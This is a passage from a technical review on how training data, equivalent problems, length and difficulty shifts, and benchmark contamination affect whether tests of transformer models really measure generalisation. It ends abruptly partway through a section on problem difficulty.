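Pruthi and colleagues conclude that shared equivalence is necessary for direct models to generalise to new combinations. Their data support this, but Ramesh and colleagues found that direct models succeed at combining substitution tables with rearrangements. No two of those 625 combinations compute the same function (unless a table or rearrangement occurs twice), so the models must have produced hundreds of new functions without equivalents to copy. The claim is therefore too broad, though it may hold for functions that act on the same feature of the input.

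Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, report a case where models did no worse on formulas whose behaviour was new to them. The models received 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs and had to write a formula that produced them, using up to six operators such as +, × or sin. The researchers listed about seven million formulas and placed them on two maps, one based on the shape of their output and the other on the structure of their code. For each map, they trained a model on formulas from a central region and tested it on formulas inside and outside that region.

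| Map | Accuracy inside the region | Accuracy outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| Code structure | 18.8% | 13.0% |

Equivalent formulas have the same outputs, so they occupy the same point on the behaviour map. No formula outside the training region could therefore have an equivalent in the training data, yet accuracy stayed the same. The outer formulas might have been easier for some other reason, which would hide a drop in accuracy caused by their novelty. The task also differs from applying a given sequence of functions, because these models write their answer symbol by symbol and can build an unfamiliar behaviour from familiar code. Whether unfamiliar behaviour is hard for a model therefore depends on what the model has to produce.

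### Equivalent sequences in S5

The 207 million sequences of four permutations from S5 have only 120 possible products. For any first three permutations, exactly one fourth permutation gives a particular product, so 120³ = 1,728,000 sequences share each product and therefore compute the same function. A random training set of 1,000 sequences has about a 97% chance of containing all 120 products, in which case δ equals 1.

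By this measure, nothing in an S5 test is new. But the direct model that Wang and colleagues trained on uniform data still failed, even though its 51.2 million training sequences included each product about 427,000 times. Shared equivalence is therefore not sufficient for success. Small equivalence groups and partial matches cannot explain the failure, because the groups are very large and the equivalences are exact.

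Padded sequences and S5 sequences differ in how easily a model can recognise an equivalent. Two equivalent padded sequences have the same functions in the same order and differ only in the position of one identity step. Two S5 sequences with the same product may have no permutation in common, so a model generally has to multiply them out to find that they are equivalent, which is the task itself. Shared equivalence inflates a score when recognising a match is easier than computing the answer. That is generally not the case for S5, so shared equivalence gives no reason to doubt the high score that the same network achieved after power-law training.

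A few S5 sequences do allow shortcuts. About 3.3% of uniform sequences contain the identity, and in about 2.5% two neighbours cancel because one is the inverse of the other. These shares are too small to matter in a uniform test, but the training mixture can change them greatly. In the runs that ranked permutations lexicographically, the identity came first. At exponent 1.5, it made up 41% of draws, so 88% of the training sequences contained it and reduced to shorter problems. These sequences may well have helped the model learn, but a test drawn from that mixture would be a poor measure of its ability to compose four permutations.

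For a group such as S5, "functionally new" needs a definition based on parts of the sequence. The fragment swaps of Chang and colleagues are one candidate, but uniform training also covers S5 thoroughly by that standard. Two pairs of permutations with the same product would occur with the same remaining two permutations in roughly 690 cases, which is ample evidence that the pairs are interchangeable.

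Another definition of novelty uses the steps of the calculation. In a left-to-right calculation, each step multiplies the product so far by the next permutation, and there are 14,400 such pairings. A sequence would count as new if it needed a pairing that never occurred at that step in training. Uniform training data includes each pairing about 3,600 times at each step, so again nothing in the test is new. An experimenter could create a new case by leaving out every sequence in which, for example, 42315 follows a running product of 12534. But this definition assumes that the model works from left to right. A model that composes neighbouring blocks, as some of those trained by Li and colleagues did, would need different pairings.

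The uniform data lacks nothing by either standard, which leaves one cause for the S5 failure: the data is hard to learn from. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) proves a limit for permutation composition like the one for hidden signs. A learner that works from averages over the data needs either very many averages or very precise ones.

### Whether recognising an equivalent counts as generalising

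A reasonable objection is that recognising the same computation in a different form is a real ability. A student who knows that 17 + 58 equals 58 + 17 without adding again has understood something about addition, and a programmer who recognises a sorting routine in unfamiliar code can predict its output without tracing each line. Nobody told the direct models which sequences were equivalent. If most programs that users submit are new versions of familiar functions, a test without equivalents would underestimate how useful a model is.

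This is generalisation, as the objection says, but the experiments show that it can be narrow. A model that had learned the rule "the identity changes nothing" would need to see only one of the seven versions of a padded sequence. Pruthi and colleagues' direct models needed to see four or five before they could handle the others. They had apparently learned that particular sequences belong together, and transferred little of the rule from one group to the next.

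Training on problems with shortcuts can also fail to teach composition. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) fine-tuned pretrained models to write programs that transform coloured grids, using a language of 119 basic operations. Some two-step programs have a one-step equivalent. For example, mirroring a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on two-step programs with one-step equivalents solved 0.6% of two-step test problems, counting a problem as solved if any of 64 attempts was correct. Training on programs with no shorter equivalent raised this to 18.3%.

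The score also depended on the examples that specified each program. A single operation may give the same outputs as a two-step program on the few grids in a training example, even if no single operation does so on every grid. When Ma and Anand did not select the grids to rule this out, the score fell from 18.3% to 6.9%. The model could then fit such examples with a single operation, without learning the combination.

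When a test includes new combinations that compute functions already seen in training, a high score can support the claim that a model handles familiar functions in unfamiliar forms, but it overstates the model's ability to combine known parts into a new function. For direct models on the substitution tables, nearly all of the score came from this overlap.

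## Testing on longer and harder problems than those trained on

Testing on longer problems is one way to avoid overlap between training and test data, at least in arithmetic. Nearly every sum of two 20-digit numbers is far larger than any sum of two 5-digit numbers, so a model can't have memorised the answers from short sums. Success on inputs longer than any in the training data is called length generalisation. Many researchers treat it as a sign that a model has learned an algorithm, because an algorithm such as column addition works for numbers of any length, unlike a memorised table.

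A random split of short problems is a much weaker test. Shintani wrote a simple program that collects the rules for single columns (two digits and an incoming carry) from 80% of all two-digit sums. It solved all the remaining sums but scored zero on a split whose training data excluded sustained carrying.

*Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) cites a conjecture by Zhou and colleagues that a transformer can generalise to longer inputs if the task has a simple enough program in RASP, a small programming language modelled on what transformers compute. Even if the conjecture is true, whether a particular model generalises to longer inputs may still depend on its training data.

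### What else changes with length

A 20-digit number has digits in places that were always empty when the training numbers had five. With absolute position encodings, where every place has its own learned vector, the model has had no chance to learn what a digit in the sixth place means. Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, trained direct models on sums of numbers with up to five digits. All of them were perfect on new sums of that size. On longer numbers, an ordinary six-layer transformer had these average scores over three runs:

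| Position encoding | 6 digits | 10 digits | 15 digits | 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 1.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Relative | 100% | 99.9% | 97.2% | 21.3% |

Transformers with relative position encodings, trained on five-digit addition, could add 15-digit numbers, but not reliably. A larger transformer with the same encoding scored only 47.3% on 15-digit addition.

Longer sums also have more carries. Adding two random 5-digit numbers produces 2.4 carries on average, and adding two 20-digit numbers produces 9.9. About 18% of 20-digit sums contain six or more carries in a row, which is impossible with five digits. To test whether carries explained the difference between the encodings, Jelassi and colleagues trained models on addition without carries, where 99 + 35 gives 24. Models with absolute encodings still failed on longer numbers and models with relative encodings still succeeded,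 so carries were not the main reason for the difference.

They also examined the errors of a model that got 57% of 20-digit sums right. Almost all its errors came in sums with at least three carries, two of them in a row, but about 98% of random 20-digit sums fit this description, so the pattern is not very informative. The finding that further carries made no difference to accuracy is more informative. The wrong answers usually had only a few wrong digits, mostly in the two highest places.

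When the numbers in a sum get longer, the answer usually gets longer too. Jelassi and colleagues tested whether this matters by asking for the sum's remainder after division by 100, which never has more than two digits. On 10-digit sums, a model with absolute position encodings got 73% right on this task, compared with 0% on ordinary addition. They conclude that a changing answer length is an important cause of failure. The comparison doesn't fully isolate answer length, because the remainder also depends on only the last two digits of each number.

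The models had much more trouble extending multiplication to longer numbers. They were trained to multiply numbers of up to five digits by numbers of up to three. When the first number had six digits, the best score with a one-digit multiplier was 12.2%, and no model got any products right with longer multipliers.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*: each digit of a sum depends mostly on nearby digits, whichever column it is in. Relative encodings suit such a rule, but multiplication in general doesn't have one. This doesn't fully explain the result with a one-digit multiplier, where each digit of the answer depends only on one digit of the long number and a carry.

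The layout of the numbers may partly explain the difference between addition and multiplication. Jelassi and colleagues wrote numbers from the left and filled the empty places with padding. With this layout, matching digits are always the same distance apart when two numbers of equal length are added, but in multiplication the distance from the last digit of the long number to the multiplier changes with the long number's length. The theory also predicts that a model with relative encodings trained on five-digit sums should fail on fewer than one in 10,000 longer ones. That prediction assumes unlimited training, and real models can fall far short of it, as the measured drop to 21% accuracy at 20 digits shows.

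### A few long examples in the training data

Jelassi and colleagues trained a model to multiply longer numbers by including a few long examples in its training set, a method they called train-set priming. With 50 examples of 35-digit numbers in a training set of 5,000, the model reached close to 100% accuracy when multiplying either 5-digit or 35-digit numbers by three-digit numbers. Fewer than 25 long examples were not enough, though extending the model to six-digit numbers took only ten. A model trained on short numbers first and long ones afterwards needed 1,000 long examples, and it lost its ability to multiply short numbers.

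The number of long examples needed grew slowly with the size of the training set, from about 30 for 1,000 examples to 70 for 10,000 and 100 for 100,000. However, the model probably got more practice with long numbers than "50 examples" implies. The training program went through the set 1,500 times, so the model saw long numbers 75,000 times. According to the paper's description of its training procedures, only the first number in each problem stays fixed, and the program picks a new second number each time. The 50 examples therefore seem to be 50 long numbers, each paired with hundreds of different multipliers.

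Priming changes what the test measures. Without priming, 35-digit products are outside the support of the training mixture, so the test measures whether the model can apply a rule to lengths it has not seen. Priming makes these products 1% of the training data, while they remain all of the test data. This is a weighting shift, and the test becomes an ordinary held-out test on a rare kind of problem. The primed model's score would be inflated if someone cited it as evidence that the model had learned long multiplication from five-digit problems alone.

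But the high score could also mean that the model had already nearly learned the skill. Fifty numbers are a tiny fraction of the 9 × 10³⁴ possible ones, so the model cannot have memorised the answers to the test. The short problems must have taught it something it could use on long ones. On this view, the unprimed score of 0% hid some generalisation, and the few long examples only showed the model how to apply what it knew to a new layout.

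Testing the primed model at other lengths helps decide between these readings. A model primed with 35-digit numbers handled 35 digits and no other new length. When Jelassi and colleagues primed a model with even lengths, it learned only those. To cover every length from six to 35, they had to include all of them in the priming. With 500 long examples, accuracy was then above 95% at every length. A person who could multiply 35-digit numbers would have no trouble with 34 digits, so the model had learned something narrower than the general method, though the changing distance between the numbers may again partly explain the failures.

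Training on longer examples of a related task can also help. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), models trained only on addition failed beyond the training length. When the training data also included longer examples of related tasks, models could often add numbers as long as those in the related tasks. The training data contained no long sums, so the models must have transferred something from the related tasks, perhaps how to handle later positions. The results differed noticeably between random seeds.

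Other researchers have since used priming or something close to it. *Reconstructing conformal field theoretical compositions with Transformers* (2026) applies it to a theoretical physics problem in which a model must identify the simpler theories that make up a combined one. Adding examples from the test range equal to 1% of the training set gave about 97% accuracy. *The Imitation Game* (2025) reports that "a small amount of long data" quickly brings step-by-step models to their best performance. But the smallest share of medium and long problems added in that study was a fifth of the training set, so "a small amount" can mean very different proportions.

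### Errors that follow a rule

A score of 0% on long problems could come from random answers or from a consistent mistake. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *It Ain't That Bad*, trained small transformers on three-digit arithmetic, with zeros filling the unused places. The models were almost perfect on new three-digit problems and got none of the longer ones right:

| Longer problem | Correct answer | Model's answer | Three-digit problem with that answer |
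|---|---|---|---|
| 1,349 + 2,705 | 4,054 | 1,054 | 349 + 705 |
| 3,128 × 4,256 | 13,312,768 | 32,768 | 128 × 256 |

The models ignored the thousands digits and solved the remaining problem correctly. This rule predicted their answers for every pair of numbers below 10,000. It also fit the training data perfectly, because the thousands digit was always zero there.

The same mistake can occur without a change in length. When Xu and colleagues set the tens digit to zero throughout training, the model learned to ignore that digit instead. Both cases are support shifts in which a familiar digit appears in a position that was always zero in training. Larger models and larger training sets gave the same pattern.

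Consistent errors can even produce a misleading partial score. In their later paper, Xu and colleagues trained models with absolute encodings on four-digit sums, where the answer was the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. A model that ignores all digits beyond the fourth from the right should do perfectly when dividing by 100, because the ignored part is always a multiple of 100. When dividing by 150, it should be right for only a third of long sums, those where the ignored part is also a multiple of 150. The measured accuracy on sums of five to nine digits was 32% to 34%. For division by 101, the prediction was 0.99% and the measured accuracy on six to nine digits was 0.9% to 1.2%. The model used the same faulty rule every time, so a score of 33% does not mean that it had partly learned to handle long numbers.

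Shintani investigated a model's failure by repairing one fault at a time. The first fault was in how the model read the layout. Adding small sums with an extra leading zero to the training data raised accuracy on such sums from 0.08% to 44%, but accuracy in the original layout fell from 92% to 59%. The model still got every genuine three-digit sum, such as 241 + 320, wrong.

The next fault concerned the hundreds digit. In the training answers it was always 0 or 1, because it only recorded a carry from the tens. The model kept treating it as a carry, so for 241 + 320 it would favour 0 over 5. Shintani added examples aimed at this error to the training data of a model with a different position encoding. The first two digits of the answer were then right in 69% of sums without a carry into the hundreds, up from 0.02%, but the last two digits were both right in only 5% of those cases. Adding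 the same amount of data similar to the original training data changed almost nothing.

Starting from a model with this fault repaired, Shintani compared four kinds of extra data. The table gives the share of three-digit sums with every digit right:

| Extra training data | No carry into hundreds | Carry into hundreds | Carry into thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 31.0% | 41.6% | 39.0% |
| Upper digits only | 32.6% | 41.4% | 37.9% |
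| Lower digits only | 39.6% | 51.2% | 46.8% |
| Lower digits with the right upper digits | 54.1% | 70.0% | 58.5% |

The model could often produce each half of the answer but had trouble joining the right halves. In a larger model, the last kind of data raised accuracy to between 72% and 75%. When that model got the first two digits right but the whole answer wrong, the tens digit was the only error in at least 95% of cases. That digit tended to be too low when there was no carry into the hundreds and too high when there was. These are very small networks, and other models may go through different stages. The method is still useful because a single score for three-digit addition would have mixed these faults together.

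### The order in which models learn skills

Errors of this kind may come from how training proceeds. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to add four numbers from 0 to 999 and measured the accuracy of each digit during training. A person would start with the units, since carries move from right to left. The models learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and the units. They did so even when the answers were written backwards, which should have made it easier to start with the units.

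Zhao and colleagues explain this by the connections the model can detect in the data at each point in training. A large hundreds digit in one of the numbers makes a large thousands digit in the answer more likely, so the model can learn from this connection right away. The units digit of a single number gives no information about the units digit of the sum, because the other numbers are random.

Once the model can predict carries, they help it predict the lower digits. When 1 is added to an unknown digit, the last digit of the answer could be anything. But if there is a carry, the unknown digit must be 9 and the last digit of the answer must be 0. Zhao and colleagues tested whether this order of learning matters by replacing the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one. After 400,000 training steps, the model was still close to guessing on most of the lower digits.

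In other tasks, the models learned several skills at once. When they sorted four numbers, they sometimes combined digits from different numbers. Given 6589 and 6682, for example, a model might write 6582 and 6689. Zhao and colleagues built test questions in which two of the numbers differed only in the hundreds and units digits. Errors of this type appeared in 6.6% of answers when the number with the larger hundreds digit had the smaller units digit, as in this example, and in 3.6% when it had the larger units digit. The total error rate on ordinary test questions was 1.7%.

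The researchers also lengthened 50 word problems from GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, by adding up to six clauses such as "his next 3 customers buy 2 DVDs each". All ten open language models they tested became less accurate as the number of clauses grew. The models often left out a term or counted one twice, which resembles the sorting errors.

Zhao and colleagues found the same learning order in larger networks, in a pretrained model with a billion parameters, and in models that wrote out some of their working. Zhong, a co-author, concludes in a blog post about the study that transformers do not learn rules unless they are given carefully designed reasoning data. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the addition models reached almost zero error on their training distribution, and the reversed learning order and the sorting errors come from different tasks.

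Learning several parts of a problem at once isn't always harmful. Jelassi and colleagues found that their models with relative position encodings learned most digits of a sum simultaneously, while those with absolute encodings learned each digit separately. They regard simultaneous learning as a key to generalising to longer numbers. The order in which a model learns skills therefore does not yet reliably predict how it will behave on harder problems.

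### The share of easy examples

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, show why training only on hard problems can fail, even for a test that contains only hard problems, when reinforcement learning rewards only a correct final answer. In their main task, the model receives a starting point and the links of two chains in jumbled order, and must name the end of the chain that contains the starting point. They prove, under standard assumptions, that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can always do this in a single step. The proof relies on the difficulty of composing permutations in S5.

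A model that starts with a slight tendency to follow the links will often jump to the other chain. Suppose it does so with probability 0.2 at each step and otherwise moves forward. After two steps it is on the right chain 68% of the time, so the reward partly reflects whether it moved correctly. After 15 steps it is on the right chain 50.02% of the time, and the reward is almost pure noise. Short chains therefore provide a usable training signal, and the model can then apply the step it has learned to longer ones.

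Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that where training problems start in a chain affects how quickly a simplified one-layer transformer learns. If a fixed share of the problems start within a fixed distance of the end, and some technical conditions hold, training time grows no faster than the square of the chain length, and the learned method works from any starting point. If every problem starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with the chain length.

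They also trained a pretrained model with three billion parameters on systems of equations and tested it on problems of difficulty 15:

| Difficulty of training problems | Accuracy at difficulty 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15, in equal shares | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10, in equal shares | 91.6% |

The model that never trained on anything harder than 10 did far better than the one that trained only on the target difficulty. Variety alone does not explain the advantage, because easy examples still helped in another comparison where Ran-Milo and colleagues kept the number of difficulty levels and the share of the hardest problems the same. But very easy problems on their own were not enough.

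*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* measures how the cost of training grows with difficulty. Its problems ask which of four statements follows from a list of facts and rules, and their depth is the number of reasoning steps in a row that the proof needs. The number of training steps needed to reach 90% accuracy was proportional to a power of the depth. For rules that can combine several conditions with "and", the results were:

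| Training problems | Exponent | Cost of doubling the depth | Cost of four times the depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy first, then harder | 1.33 | 2.5 times | 6 times |
| All depths in equal shares | 1.70 | 3.2 times | 11 times |
| Greatest depth only | 2.36 | 5.1 times | 26 times |

Learning from only the hardest problems took a lot of training, but unlike in the theorem by Ran-Milo and colleagues, the amount did not grow exponentially. The pretrained model could probably already solve some deep problems, and the range of depths was limited. For the richest set of rules, starting with easy problems lowered the exponent from 2.60 to 2.30, a smaller gain.

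Models trained on problems up to depth 12 or 14 stayed above chance on somewhat deeper problems but fell to chance at about three times the training depth. The results of a length test can therefore depend heavily on how far its problems exceed the training range.

In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026), models trained only on final answers, without written reasoning, stayed near chance on modular tasks at twice the training length. This held whether the training data had one fixed length, a uniform mix of lengths, or lengths that increased during training. Easy examples can make a hard task learnable, but a model that answers directly can still fail to learn a method that works at any length.

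### Large symmetric groups from small ones

Problems can also become harder without becoming longer. In *Learning the symmetric group*, Petschack, Garbali and de Gier (2025) trained a transformer on sequences of swaps among at most ten objects, then tested it on sequences involving up to 25. The model had to give the final arrangement without writing out the intermediate ones. Its accuracy on the test sequences was close to 100%, even though ten objects have about 3.6 million possible orders and 25 have about 1.6 × 10²⁵.

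The design removes most of the incidental changes that complicate tests with longer numbers. Every sequence had 24 swaps. If an arrangement needed fewer, Petschack and colleagues filled the remaining places with swaps that cancel out, a method they call identity augmentation. Training therefore used every position. They also chose the ten objects at random from all 25 for each example, so the model could practise every possible swap.

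No training sequence involved more than ten objects, whereas a random sequence of 24 swaps usually involves more than 20. The padding therefore can't leak the answer to a test sequence that moves more than ten objects. The high score is good evidence that the model can combine familiar swaps on a larger scale, but we can infer little from it about longer sequences or objects that weren't in the training data.

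A second experiment allowed only swaps between neighbours, with ten objects in training and 16 in the test. At first, each training sequence used a single block of ten neighbouring places somewhere among the 16. Models trained this way did poorly on the full group. Petschack and colleagues suspect that these models merely located the block and solved the smaller problem inside it. They then split the ten places into several blocks of varying sizes, which could lie apart or overlap, and accuracy on 16 objects rose to nearly 100%. They still consider it an open question whether the models have found a general algorithm.

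## Pretrained language models, whose training data is mostly unknown

Outsiders rarely know exactly what a pretrained language model was trained on, whereas Petschack and colleagues knew exactly what their training sequences contained. A pretrained model learns from trillions of words of web pages, books and code before its developers train it further for particular uses. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that most developers publish no figures on the overlap between their training data and the tests, and that outsiders cannot measure this overlap without the data.

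Researchers therefore do not know the support of the training mixture or how well it covers a skill. They have either searched the few public training sets, or controlled only the last stage of training and compared models before and after it.

### Copies, duplicates and practice

Suppose a test asks how many eggs are left when Tom buys 4 boxes of 6 and breaks 5. Training data could prepare a model for this question in several ways:

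- Exact contamination: the question appears word for word.
- A semantic duplicate: a farmer fills 4 trays with 6 eggs each and drops 5 of them.
- Training on the test task: no document matches the question, but thousands contain other short word problems with one number as the answer.

If the training data contains an exact copy of a test problem, a model can recite the answer. If it contains a semantic duplicate, as with the equivalent programs from LiveCodeBench, the model can pass by recognising a computation it has already seen. Training on the same kind of task doesn't reveal any answers, but it moves the training mixture closer to the test mixture.

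Developers usually filter out training texts that share a run of words with a test question. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) note that such filters miss semantic duplicates, an overlap they call soft contamination. Some developers now check for it. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test problems by exact wording, near-duplicate text and meaning. Checking every pair, about five million in this case, is feasible for a small fine-tuning set but not for a whole pretraining corpus.

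No filter removes training examples of the test task, and developers may add them on purpose. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), for example, describes a way to score pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and answers.

### Searching the training data of Olmo 3

Spiesberger and colleagues searched the published training data of Olmo 3 for duplicates of benchmark problems. They converted 1% of the pretraining text and all of the fine-tuning data into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each problem in two programming benchmarks, they took the 100 closest texts from each part of the data and had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judge which were duplicates. For ZebraLogic they checked the ten closest texts for exact copies, and for MuSR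 they inspected the closest matches by hand.

| Benchmark | Problems | Share with a match in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Short Python programs | 100% (semantic duplicates) |
| CodeForces | Programming contests | 77.5% (semantic duplicates) |
| ZebraLogic | Logic grid puzzles | 49.5% (exact copies) |
| MuSR | Murder mysteries | None found |

These shares depend on how much text is examined. When the researchers examined only the single closest text, the CodeForces figure fell to 28.4%. They expect that searching the remaining 99% of the pretraining text would find more duplicates. But their definition of a duplicate includes texts that contain only part of a problem or a larger version of it, so some matches would help a model less than a full duplicate would.

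The ZebraLogic copies were in the data for reinforcement learning, the last stage of Olmo 3's training. Olmo 3 scored 18% on the benchmark after the first stage of fine-tuning, 28.4% after the second and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates in the data for the second stage of fine-tuning, so they attribute that stage's 10.4-point gain to better reasoning and the last 4.5 points to the copies. Some of those 4.5 points could also come from general improvement, since reinforcement learning used other data too.

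### What duplicates do to a score

Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect directly by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the problems in a benchmark, then testing it on both halves. They made the semantic duplicates themselves, for example by writing a new story around the same murder.

| Fine-tuning data | MuSR: seen / unseen half | ZebraLogic: seen / unseen half | MBPP: seen / unseen half |
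|---|---|---|---|
| None (whole benchmark) | 66.0% | 36.9% | 46.4% |
| Exact copies | 87.9% / 87.3% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% |
| Semantic duplicates | 86–88% / 86–88% | 28–39% / 28–37% | 55.1% / 53.6% |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points on problems it had never seen in any form. It had evidently learned something common to MuSR mysteries, which all come from one generator. But its score on True Detective, another benchmark of detective stories, stayed between 27% and 30%. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation. Although the new MuSR score is accurate for MuSR, it overstates how well the model solves mysteries in general.

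The other benchmarks behaved differently. Exact copies of MBPP problems raised the score by 17 points on the seen half and only 2 on the unseen half, which looks like memorisation. Semantic duplicates of MBPP problems raised scores on both halves and also raised the score on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, from 55% to 67%, so the gain went beyond memorising MBPP problems. Semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic problems barely changed the score or lowered it.

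Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model than Olmo 3, wrote the worked solutions used for the fine-tuning. Some of Olmo 3's gain on unseen problems may therefore come from imitating better reasoning on this kind of problem. On MuSR, the fine-tuned model did better when a better model had written the solutions.

Fine-tuning only on duplicates is also extreme. To test a more realistic proportion, Spiesberger and colleagues replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with duplicates of 125 MuSR problems, four for each. They based this rate on their estimate that about 4 in every 10,000 training texts duplicate any given MBPP problem. That estimate seems high, because MBPP has 257 problems, so about a tenth of all training texts would duplicate one of them unless many texts match several problems.

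| | Olmo 3 | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 42.8% | 40.4% |
| After clean fine-tuning | 50.0% | 53.6% |
| With duplicates, on the 125 duplicated problems | 66.4% | 65.6% |
| With duplicates, on the other 125 | 54.4% | 52.0% |

Compared with clean fine-tuning, the duplicates added 16 and 12 points on the problems they matched. (The paper's text gives 12 points for Olmo 3, which does not agree with its table.) On the other problems the differences were +4.4 and −1.6 points, but with 125 problems, chance alone easily produces differences of 5 points. So a small share of duplicates can clearly inflate the score on the duplicated problems, but there is no good evidence yet that it raises the score on the rest.

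### Giving every model the same practice

Practice on the test task is harder to search for, because nearly any text could count as practice. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, dealt with it by giving every model more. They compared 56 pretrained models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. To separate the effect of a model's age from that of its size and training budget, they fitted the formula

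A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is the computation used in pretraining, r is the score from guessing and c is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the lead of the newer models at equal computation. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same practice data and fitted the formula again. The data consisted of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K.

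| Comparison | Lead on MMLU | Lead on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer over older models, as released | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| The same models after equal practice | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Older models with practice over the same models without | 8.6 points | 22.3 points |
| Both groups after further equal practice | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |

The lower two rows are a check on the method. Practice alone produced a lead about as large as the newer models' lead, and equalizing practice removed it.

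Memorised answers probably do not explain the newer models' lead. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, are usually scored by taking the option to which the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question, and newer models had no lead under this procedure. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed all the options with the same questions, as in MMLU, newer models led by roughly as much as they did on MMLU. A model that had memorised the answers should have done well in both layouts. The leading zeros in Shintani's additions similarly changed the score without changing the content.

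Practice on the test task also revealed generalisation that had been hidden in smaller models. Some abilities had seemed to emerge suddenly once models reached a certain size, because smaller ones scored no better than chance. With more practice, smaller models scored above chance too, and the sudden rise in scores gradually disappeared.

Comparing the models after equal training on the task suggests that the newer ones were mostly no better before they had trained on such problems. It does not show that their original scores were wrong. A model that scores 19 points higher on GSM8K as released is more useful for such problems to someone who will not train it further.

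Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 24 benchmarks and 61 models, all with 14 billion parameters or fewer. They used Kendall's τ to measure how closely two benchmarks agree on the ranking of models. It is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Giving the models equal training before each test raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks then agreed on about 88% of model pairs on average, up from 76%. Much of the disagreement between benchmarks had apparently come from differences in how well the models had been prepared.

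Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples from each of several sources, and its accuracy on a set of competition problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. They therefore tried a method that needs only one solved example, which teaches the format. The model then practises on the test questions without the answers, and the training program rewards it for giving its most frequent answer.

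In published results, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that developers had fine-tuned for reasoning outscored the original model by 27 points on average. The lead almost vanished after Wang and Heckel applied their method, which gives models equal practice, to all of them. However, a version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, stayed ahead.

### Training on the test questions

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, asked what a model gains from training on the actual test. They took one copy of a model, trained it on a benchmark's training questions, and trained another copy on the test questions. Both then took the test. The Oracle Performance Gap is

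OPG = (P_test − P_train) / P_test

where P_test is the accuracy of the copy trained on the test questions and P_train that of the other copy. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. HeadQA consists of medical exam questions, and the other benchmarks are mathematics.

| Benchmark | Before training | Reinforcement learning on training questions | Reinforcement learning on test questions | OPG | OPG with imitation |
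|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | −0.05% | 34.6% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| DeepScaler | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% | 0.7% | 36.0% |
| HeadQA | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 0.5% | 32.0% |

The 2025 preprint of the paper gave 74.8% and 74.4% for MATH, before the researchers averaged over ten evaluation runs. The gap also stayed small with a Llama model, with another reinforcement learning method and on three other benchmarks.

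Chen and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks are too weak. They argue that if seeing the test in advance doesn't help, success on unseen questions is no longer a useful sign of generalisation.

The small gap could also come from the training method. Reinforcement learning does not show the model the correct answer and only marks its attempts right or wrong. In this study the model made five attempts at each question in each of five passes, so it received 25 marks per question, which leaves little to memorise. The copy trained on the MATH test still got 26% of those questions wrong, so its score is a poor estimate of the most a model could gain from training on test questions.

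The results for imitation support this interpretation. When the models learned by copying solutions, the gap on MATH was 35% with the same test questions. The benchmark can therefore show a difference between seen and unseen questions if the training method lets the model memorise them. The comparison is rough because imitation worked badly. Even the copy of the model that learned to imitate the MATH test answers scored 64.2%, less than the model had scored before this training.

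Wang and Heckel's results suggest the same. They applied their method to one half of a set of MATH problems, and the models scored almost equally well on both halves. If reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model to use abilities it already has, practice on any similar questions should work about equally well. On MATH, a tenth of the training questions was enough to raise the 7-billion-parameter model to 73.6%. If so, the near-zero gap between the halves would mean that the improvement carries over to new questions from the same distribution, which is what a held-out test is supposed to measure.

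### Difficulty and distance

Chen and colleagues also trained five specialists, each on MATH problems of one difficulty level, and tested each on the training problems of all five levels. Gemini 2.5 Pro had assigned the levels. The results for three of the specialists were:

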